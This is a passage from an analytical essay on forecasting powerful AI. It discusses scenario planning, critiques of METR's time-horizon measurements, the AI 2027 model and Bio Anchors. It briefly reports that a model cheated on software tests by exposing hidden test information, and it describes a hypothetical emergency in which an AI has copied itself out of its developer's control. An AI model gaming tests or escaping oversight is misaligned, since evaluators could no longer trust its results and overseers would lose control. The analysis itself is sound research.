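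Since Lifland agreed that the model's inputs were imprecise, DiGiovanni wondered, fairly, why Lifland's group still reported precise distributions, which he thought might mislead readers. A model-builder can reasonably use exact numbers to show how her model works, but she can also run it with several sets of inputs and report the resulting range of medians.

Such a range gives less guidance than a single number, but the costs in the table show that how much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the minister gives the trend a 40 per cent chance and divides the remaining 60 per cent between a plateau and faster progress. Preparing always has a lower expected cost than waiting, and it has a lower expected cost than restricting as long as the chance of faster progress is below about 42 per cent. If her range for faster progress is 10 to 30 per cent, she should prepare, and a more exact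 estimate wouldn't change that. If her range is 20 to 55 per cent, either preparing or restricting could have the lower expected cost.

When the evidence doesn't settle whether to prepare, it is more honest to tell the public so and choose on other grounds, such as which policy is easier to reverse, than to insist on a single number. Someone who picked 35 per cent and prepared would be basing the decision on a number she couldn't defend against 45.

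### Scenarios for AI in 2030

Several official bodies now present AI policy as preparing for several possible futures. The best-known example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by more than a hundred experts, backed by over thirty governments. It presents four scenarios for 2030 as plausible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed them with expert advice.

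In the first scenario, progress stalls. AI systems in 2030 can quickly do many tasks that would take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a lot of human help. This could happen if larger training runs brought diminishing returns, computing resources ran short, investment fell sharply or nobody found a major new algorithm. In the law firm Trowers' summary of the other three, if progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants but still have trouble learning and acting on their own. If progress continues, they become expert collaborators that do professional tasks with a lot of autonomy. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at the thinking involved in remote work.

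Unlike a forecast, OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) gives readers no basis for treating one scenario as the default. But "plausible" might mean a 3 per cent chance or a 50 per cent chance, and Schneider would expect readers to supply their own probabilities. The report has about twenty pages on the scenarios and about one on which futures are plausible. New evidence can also change which futures are plausible. In the first scenario, the gains run into limits after 2025, but METR found in late 2026 that some abilities were still improving exponentially. A stall could still begin in 2027, but the claim that one began at the end of 2025 now looks hard to defend.

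The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies. Two involve slower progress, two involve continued progress and one involves a sudden acceleration, so AI capabilities improve in all five. The scenarios assume that the British government does nothing new, which lets officials use the same set to compare different policies. This assumption also avoids confusion about whether a stated risk already accounts for the government's response.

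The office put estimates of likelihood out of scope, but its summary still includes several, such as that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that systems will likely work even more autonomously by 2030. An official who reads this will reasonably conclude that she can worry less about a complete stall. She may be right, but the office hasn't told her how confident the experts were.

Researchers have also proposed ways to turn scenarios into plans. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and don't prepare companies and governments to respond together if prevention fails. It proposes a public registry of possible emergencies. One might be an AI model that has copied itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. AI companies,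 cloud providers, government agencies and operators of power grids and other essential services would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. Companies and agencies can agree to take part even if they disagree about how likely the emergency is.

Mengesha also proposes that participants put up money, which they would lose if they didn't act when their own conditions were met. This addresses the problem that people can ignore the signs they set out to watch. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing policy, such as AI carrying out software projects of several weeks on its own, or doing more than half of AI research. But they warn against automatic trip wires, and note that AI has passed professional exams and reached the top of difficult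 benchmarks without any single achievement changing policy much. Their caution is understandable, since a threshold chosen today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a sign that doesn't commit anyone to act will probably have as little effect on policy as the exam results did.

Others have made similar proposals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators who can act early and expand their response later. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) rejects reliance on one forecast of progress to 2030 but does not test its own model empirically. At RAND, Girven and his colleagues have run 52 exercises in which officials, researchers and executives respond to an imaginary AI crisis for two hours. A forum post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, suggests using existing software to generate thousands of AI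 scenarios.

None of these projects has repeated what Lempert and colleagues did in 2003, when they built a model and searched it for futures in which a policy failed. Doing this for AI would require a model of how licensing or testing affects AI progress and its harms. Researchers could write several crude models and see which policies avoid failure in all of them, but the results would be limited by the range of models they tried.

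### Who decides which futures count

The main objection to planning this way is that somebody has to choose the futures, and that choice partly substitutes for assigning probabilities. When the Government Office for Science developed its first set of scenarios in 2023, it identified five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. It removed those it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. An official who plans only for the final five treats the others as if they had no chance of happening.

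Adding a future to the table can change the best policy under Savage's rule. Suppose an adviser persuades the minister to add a fourth future, in which AI runs out of control, with invented costs of 400 for waiting, 300 for preparing and 100 for restricting. The largest regret from preparing rises from 20 to 200, while the largest regret from restricting stays at 30, so the minister should now restrict. The rule gives this answer whether the new future has a 20 per cent chance or a one-in-a-billion chance.

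Adding a policy can have an equally strange effect. In the original three futures, suppose someone proposes shutting down all AI, at a cost of 15 if progress speeds up and 200 otherwise. Nobody using Savage's rule would choose this. But it would have the lowest cost in the fast future, which raises the largest regret from preparing to 35, so the rule would pick restricting, whose largest regret is 30. A lobbyist who understood the rule could propose a terrible policy just to help another one win.

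Lempert and colleagues note that Savage's rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters and that participants can manipulate it. This is partly why they look at regret across many futures instead of only at the worst one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) discuss this approach in *Tough enough?* as a norm they call robust satisficing, which roughly means choosing a policy that does well enough across the range of futures. But a policy that does well in 900 of 1,000 futures is impressive only if the other 100 aren't the likely ones. Counting futures this way treats them as about equally likely, and the count depends on how the analyst programmed the computer to generate them.

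The forum post *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* accepts that the choice of scenarios can be arbitrary. It cites research on how to find the relevant ones and still prefers methods for planning under deep uncertainty to what governments do by default. That seems right as far as it goes, since a government that plans around one forecast also chooses a scenario but considers only that one.

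Lempert and colleagues give a better answer by bringing in probabilities at the end. Once the analysts know which futures would change the decision, they can work out how likely those futures would have to be to change it. In the example with four futures, suppose the original three are equally likely. Preparing then has a lower expected cost than restricting if the chance of AI running out of control is below about 2.4 per cent. If the minister is sure that AI will level off unless it runs out of control, the limit rises to about 11 per cent. She can decide without a date for powerful AI or a probability for every future, but she still has to judge whether the chance of AI running out of control is above or below a few per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that kind of estimate too unreliable to guide policy.

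## Whether a benchmark trend can date powerful AI

People who expect powerful AI soon often point to METR's graph of time horizons, and a minister who has to judge the chance of fast progress will probably see it. To get a date from the graph, a forecaster has to assume that METR's measurements are sound, that horizons will keep growing at a rate she can estimate, and that a particular horizon would mean powerful AI had arrived. Even if the first two assumptions are right, an error in the third could put her date off by decades.

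### Criticisms of METR's measurements

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. His main complaint is about the people whose times METR used. For most tasks in its original paper, METR had about three successful attempts, by people it found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, and offered a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task.

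These people were also new to the tasks. METR gave some of them problems from its own software, which its engineers solved 5 to 18 times faster. A model with a five-hour horizon might therefore replace an hour or less of work by someone who knows the code.

METR concedes much of this. In the note on the measure's limits, Thomas Kwa of METR agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. He also warns that a 50 per cent horizon of five hours doesn't mean people can hand AI every task shorter than that, because some work isn't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

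Witkin's other complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer has to be able to grade them, they involve no other people, and they rarely penalise a single mistake. METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", and none of the models in the original paper succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this much less impressive finding its main result. However, the paper also found that scores on the messier half were rising at a similar pace to scores on the other half.

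The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in 2025 that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Some of METR's own evidence supports them. METR found in a follow-up study that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also says he still doesn't know why OpenAI found no relation, in a set of paid programming jobs, between the price of a job and a model's success at it.

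A 40- to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, so if screen-based horizons also double every seven months, they are three to four years behind software. That would only be a delay, but someone who expects AI to take over office work when it can write programs that take a person a month could be wrong by several years.

### Which errors change the slope

A uniform error wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Witkin argues that METR's errors are probably not uniform. Experts might save little time on a one-minute task and a lot on a long one. If so, METR has overstated the long horizons most, and growth is slower than it looks.

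Kwa replies that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even an error that grows with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. We can check this with Witkin's figures. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If METR's estimates were right for the shortest tasks but 5 times too long for the longest, the range would cover only about 11 doublings, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 8.5. If they were 18 times too long for the longest tasks, it would become about 10 months. These are substantial corrections, but horizons would still be growing exponentially.

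Other errors may make growth look slower than it was. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the people METR watched spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That makes short tasks look longer than they are, so METR may have overstated the horizons of older models too.

Witkin also worries that models have seen some of the answers in training, since many of the tasks or their solutions are public. In March 2026, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks and found that most models' 50 per cent horizons changed by no more than about 10 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.6's changed much more.

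The same set of tests showed that METR's method can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the curve has to be flatter to fit the failures, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. METR also tried several other reasonable curves, which reduced the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent.

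METR also estimated how noisy the human times are. About 80 per cent of individual attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the tasks that look longest are often ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction. The noise made little difference to estimates for models before Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025.

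Because this error mainly affects the newest models, it can make recent progress look too fast. Lee's rounded figures give OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every 3.4 months. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should be 7 hours, the doubling time is 4.1 months. If the trend starts from GPT-4's 4 minutes in March 2023, the same correction changes the doubling time only from 4.7 to 5.2 months. Nobody has timed most of the longer tasks, and one of Kwa's colleagues made the similar point that if METR's researchers have consistently misjudged their length, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025.

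Witkin is right that METR's confidence intervals are too narrow. METR calculates them by repeatedly redrawing its sample of tasks and attempts, but it treats the human times as exact. He goes too far, though, when he says that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. No plausible error in the human times could account for all of the growth from seconds to hours over several years.

Cheating may be a bigger problem for newer models. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same software. For example, the model submitted code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimates of the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR didn't consider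 any of them reliable.

No way of scoring these attempts is clearly right. If METR counts them as failures, it may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating. If it counts them as successes, it credits the model with work it didn't do. If it leaves them out, the remaining attempts may be on easier tasks. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings. If newer models keep cheating more than older ones, the choice of scoring rule will also change the trend's slope. Even a model that didn't cheat would have been hard to measure, because only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

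### Exponential curves and S-curves

Even if METR solved all these problems, a forecaster would still have to decide how long the growth will last, since exponential growth always ends eventually. Marcus illustrates this with a baby. A 3.5-kilogram newborn might double her weight in five months, and if she kept doubling at that rate, she would weigh about 59,000 tonnes on her tenth birthday.

Nobody makes this mistake about babies because we have all seen children stop growing. We haven't seen AI stop improving, so we don't know whether horizons will level off at twenty hours or twenty years. Marcus's example is a good reason not to extend the trend indefinitely, but it doesn't help a forecaster judge whether a slowdown will come before or after powerful AI.

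The data may not tell her either. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then slowing as they approach a ceiling. In the commonest version, the logistic curve, the horizon H at any time is

H = E / (1 + E/K)

Here E is what the horizon would have been if exponential growth had continued, and K is the ceiling. Rearranging this gives

1 − H/E = H/K

The left side is the fraction by which the horizon has fallen below the exponential curve, and the right side is the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. When the horizon is at a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below the curve, and at half the ceiling it is 50 per cent below.

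If horizons could never exceed 120 hours, or three working weeks, the slowdown would have put Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon just 10 per cent below the exponential trend. Nobody could have noticed, because METR's confidence interval for that model was far wider. If the trend doubled every four months, the shortfall would take about another year to reach 50 per cent. Even then, a single model wouldn't show whether growth had slowed, because METR's errors have typically been a factor of two in each direction.

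titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, shows what happens when someone tries to find the ceiling anyway. AI 2027's forecasters had fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research tasks. titotal fitted one without telling the computer where the ceiling was, and it put the ceiling almost exactly at the best score so far. titotal doesn't believe this result and says that such a fit can't locate the ceiling until growth has clearly begun to slow.

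The forecasters had instead assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. They reported that any ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 gave much the same date. But every ceiling in that range is above 1.5, so they had already assumed that AI would pass the best human. If the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach the best human's level.

It is just as hard to tell whether growth is accelerating. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the eleven horizons METR had published by then, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by explaining away a few data points that didn't fit. The predicted arrival of superhuman coders ranged from mid-2026 to never, depending on the curve and the horizon required.

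New measurements can at least rule out the most extreme curves, though the slower ones are harder to tell apart. The two fastest curves required an 80 per cent horizon of six working weeks by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes in February, so reaching six weeks would have taken nearly eight doublings in the following months, which would have been extraordinary.

A forecaster can do better by asking what drives the growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, suspected in December 2025 that horizons had been growing faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the computation used in training, companies can't increase it faster than they increase the total, so he expected growth to fall back towards its earlier rate. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had sped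 up is some evidence against him, but he had given a reason for a slowdown and a rough idea of when to look for it, neither of which Marcus's example of the baby provides.

### How AI 2027 got a date from a time horizon

The timelines model behind AI 2027 shows how much a forecaster has to add to METR's trend to get a date. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which is a narrower target than powerful AI. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

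The forecast has two versions. The simpler one starts with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon AI would need to become a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose six working weeks and Lifland ten years. A program calculates when the horizon would reach that length, adds time for the AI to become cheap and fast, and then brings the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research. It repeats this many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

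In about 45 per cent of these runs, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first took 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. However many doublings there are, the total time can never exceed

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months, the horizon is infinite. This sum doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon that AI needs to reach. The table compares this curve with one on which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and leaves out the program's other adjustments.

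| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time if each is 10% quicker | Time if all take 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks | 46 | 45 months | 17 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 45 months | 20 years |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed by a factor of about 80 over how capable a superhuman coder would have to be, but on the accelerating curve this changes the date by only eight months. When a Reddit user ran the full program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. titotal admits that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it eventually gives absurd results, but thinks that one this strange needs strong evidence.

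### What the forecasters replied

In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues say that the nanosecond test shortens the AI's starting horizon without lengthening its doubling time to match. If doublings get quicker as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. By the model's own rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon.

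This is a good answer to the test, but it doesn't support the assumption that each doubling is 10 per cent quicker than the last, which nobody had measured. At 10 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. At 5 per cent it would take 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would take 30. The original program used exactly 10 per cent in every accelerating run, so its range of dates left out the uncertainty in this figure, which was one of the largest.

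The group's main reason for expecting acceleration comes from METR's original paper. An AI that could do every task people can do, at a high enough success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Horizons that only double at a fixed rate never become infinite, so if such an AI arrives, growth must speed up before then.

titotal finds infinite horizons implausible. Taken literally, an infinite horizon would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time, and titotal thinks people could accomplish a great deal in a very long but finite time. The group replies that the AI doesn't have to do endless tasks. It needs to succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of any length that people have managed to finish, and it would get more time and computation for the longer ones. That seems plausible for an AI much better than any human programmer.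 But the acceleration might come only at the very end. The group considers this possible, though it expects to see signs earlier.

It also argues that long tasks have more in common than short ones do. A two-minute task may depend on knowing a particular fact, while a long project mostly needs planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learned these skills might go from one-year to two-year projects fairly easily. titotal doubts this for current models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

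Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be before working out what his answers implied. His comparison of tasks taking hours with tasks taking weeks implied that each doubling would take about 7 per cent less effort than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30 per cent less. By his own estimates, then, the model's curve accelerated too much at first and too little later. He found no better curve that was equally simple, and chose 8 per cent for the next model. This was an honest way to check a guess, but the result is still one person's guess about projects that no AI had yet completed.

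### Corrections and later dates

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would have described the past correctly. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only about 60 per cent of the speed it would have had with the AI of 2024. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by just 3 to 30 per cent since then.

The cause was a programming error. In the model, AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast, and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the program took the geometric mean of these two numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant it to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. Fixing the error made the median date nine months later.

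The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, 500 dollars each. After all the corrections, including a few the group found itself, the simpler version's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent. AI Futures Project points out that 30 per cent is still a serious possibility, and that mistakes are normal in a young field.

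Both points are fair, and outsiders could find the mistakes only because the group had published its code. But corrections to the model had moved the median by more than two years, even though METR's measurements hadn't changed. Most of the errors in METR's data could not move it that far.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made a larger revision. With the forecasters' middle estimates, it predicted a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, about five years later than the January 2027 date from the old model with accelerating horizons. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate programming. Another year came from including the computation that researchers need for experiments, and another from expecting companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. The group says these improvements to the model changed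 its views more than new evidence did.

AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In a later update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier still and said its evidence had improved.

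These movements show how much each date depends on the model, not that the forecasters are careless. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his other inputs fixed and replaced accelerating horizon growth with a plain exponential curve, which delayed his forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. Kwa's remark that one parameter can move the date between 2028 and 2050 is about the same choice, because that parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last.

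When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, while 2027 was the single most likely year. Many readers also mistook 2027 for the group's median. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the authors tried to choose the most likely course for the most important matters, including timelines, and then had to add details they knew were individually unlikely.

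### From long programming tasks to powerful AI

AI 2027's forecasters knew that a high score on METR's tasks wouldn't be enough for a superhuman coder. In their preferred version of the model, AI first has to master month-long tasks with clear instructions and automatic tests, then close several further gaps, such as coping with much larger and more complicated software. By titotal's count, their middle estimates were about 18 months for the first stage, which was based on time horizons, and about 24 months for the remaining gaps. They had no trend for most of those gaps, so they estimated them directly. More than half of the wait after the starting benchmark therefore came from judgement, though people often describe the model as an extrapolation.

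A superhuman coder would still not be powerful AI. AI research also requires what the group calls research taste, which means choosing promising directions and learning the right things from experiments. Companies can train AI on programming because a computer can check the answers, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful tests for AI, according to Newsroom America.

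The long tasks have a similar limitation. All of METR's original tasks were self-contained, whereas people usually do months-long projects together and get advice along the way. METR's Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal supervision from a manager, or entirely on its own. METR couldn't answer this because none of its tasks involved working with a person.

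METR has started measuring AI's contribution to research more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers had already made 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated how much could be spent on each model before people would have achieved more for the same money, and the results ranged from nothing to $3,300. METR put the human cost of each 1 per cent improvement at about $2,500, so even the best model was cheaper than people only for the first small gain.

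This is closer to what a forecaster needs to know, because it includes the cost of failed ideas and compares AI with people at the same job. But it covers only one problem, METR is unsure how much the human work cost, and six models are too few to establish a trend. METR (2026) also gave Claude Opus 5.5 five different tasks, including a limited-budget version of the same training problem and a set of conceptual arguments, to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic.

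### How far the trend reaches

METR's trend supports a forecast that leading models will be able to do considerably longer software tasks in a year, provided the tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. If horizons double every three months, they will be 16 times as long in a year, and if they double every seven months, about three times as long. The range is wide but useful to someone designing next year's safety tests or deciding how soon companies need better defences against automated hacking.

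To go further, a forecaster has to state her additional assumptions. Suppose she gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will have an 80 per cent horizon of one month by 2030. If that happens, she gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will soon be able to replace the programmers at a leading company. If it can, she gives a 50 per cent chance that it will match the best researchers' judgement within two more years. Her probability for powerful AI by this route in the early 2030s is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent.

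A critic might accept her 70 per cent but put the other two figures at 30 and 20 per cent, for a product of about 4 per cent. Both would have to raise their estimates somewhat, because powerful AI could arrive by another route or a step could succeed later than assumed. They could agree on every time horizon METR has measured and still differ by a factor of five. Repeated tests of research judgement would help them more than another year of longer programming tasks.

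## Whether analogies can supply the missing numbers

Before METR began timing tasks, people who wanted to predict when powerful AI would arrive mostly extrapolated the growth in computation. To get a date from that trend, they had to know how much computation powerful AI would need. Nobody had built powerful AI, so they estimated the amount by analogy with the human brain.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with pioneering this method. They estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and predicted human-level AI for about the time when computers would match it. By this account, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that in the 1988 book Moravec expected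 transformative effects between 2010 and 2030, and that 2010 was only when a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power.

### How Bio Anchors works

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, rather than to run one. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, mattered partly because Open Philanthropy had asked for it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), put the organization's wealth at 20 billion dollars, probably most of the money in AI safety.

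Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which she defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The world economy's annual growth rate rose from about 0.1 per cent before 1700 to about 1 per cent after 1850. Transformative AI would be software that could cause another tenfold rise, from today's 2 or 3 per cent to 20 or 30 per cent, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

The arithmetic is simple. If effective compute grows by a factor g every year, then

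years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(g)

Training GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how many operations it would take to train powerful AI.

One anchor is a human lifetime. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years contain about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. Cotra doubted that machines would learn as efficiently as people do, so she raised the figure to about 10²⁸.

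Three anchors assume a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain and is trained with the methods of 2020. They differ in how long the network has to act before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, while a model learning to run a company might have to act for a year first. The longer the network has to act, the more computation each training example takes.

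The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The model is very small, but each change to a genome took a whole generation to test, so training the model this way would still take a lot of computation. The last anchor is all the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Operations needed with 2020 methods |
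|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Network, feedback within minutes | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ |
| Network, feedback within hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Network, feedback within months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that none of the six anchors was right. The three anchors that require the least computation have a combined weight of 35 per cent, and the fourth brings the total to 65 per cent, so the halfway point falls within the fourth anchor's range. She thought there was about an even chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough, which is twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used.

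Then she estimated how fast the supply of computation would grow. She expected its price to halve every two and a half years, and companies to spend 1 billion dollars on the largest training run in 2025 and double that every two years, until they approached a limit set by the size of the economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Combining these estimates, she got a median date of about 2052.

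### The objections at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of powerful AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast powerful AI for the year when a supercomputer uses 20 watts. He thought counting operations was just as uninformative, even if it seems more natural, because a machine that works differently from a brain could need far more operations or far fewer. He also expected researchers to find new methods that no smooth trend in algorithms would capture. If current methods would not produce powerful AI until the 2050s, people would probably discover better ones before then, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

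Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that computation had grown by many more orders of magnitude than the number of researchers. He thought forecasters should therefore give computation particular weight, along with labour and time. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this justified the neural network anchors. She argued that no realistic amount of extra computation would make ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, as good as GPT-3, so a forecaster also has to predict when somebody will invent the right algorithm. She thought the biological comparisons might at best justify upper limits.

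Some of this disagreement arises because the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which task the researcher chooses. Christiano described an example from computer chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 world computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware, winning would have cost well over 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore looks much more important for that task, as Shulman said. But algorithms look more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs hardly improve on faster machines.

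The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that Cotra's report mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, somebody will eventually be able to afford the amount in any of her anchors, including a rerun of evolution. He added that her forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper on image recognition, and that she had admitted spending less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

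Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the report more for the bounds it sets than for its median. The evolution anchor best suits this more modest claim, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. But the anchor isn't a guaranteed upper bound, because it counts the computation done by animals' brains and leaves out the world they lived in. Cotra was only fairly confident that simulating a suitable world would take less computation than simulating the brains.

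### The growth rates six years later

Nostalgebraist's passing remark turned out to be the important one. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI figures that John Crox used in 2025 to check a later version of the model. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3. Her source had found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark, while nobody can yet practise on transformative AI.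 The adjustment was sensible, but progress turned out to be faster than the AlexNet rate. Later research found that the rate varies about tenfold between easy tasks such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones.

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at the assumed rate of 3.6 times a year (12 / log₁₀(3.6)) and 11.7 years at the observed rate of 10.7 times a year (12 / log₁₀(10.7)). Correcting only the assumed rate of algorithmic progress would have reduced the wait to about 13 years, while correcting only the growth in physical computation would have reduced it to about 18. Even at a constant 3.6 times a year, the date would be about 2042. Cotra's median was ten years later mainly because she expected growth to slow.

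Alexander concludes that the anchors themselves hardly mattered. If you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with feedback within hours or days, the median barely changes. He says the choice between the three network anchors doesn't register much across twelve orders of magnitude. The same formula, with growth held constant from 2020, suggests otherwise:

| Anchor | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
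|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Network, feedback within minutes | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Network, feedback within hours or days | 21 | 11 |
| Network, feedback within months or years | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

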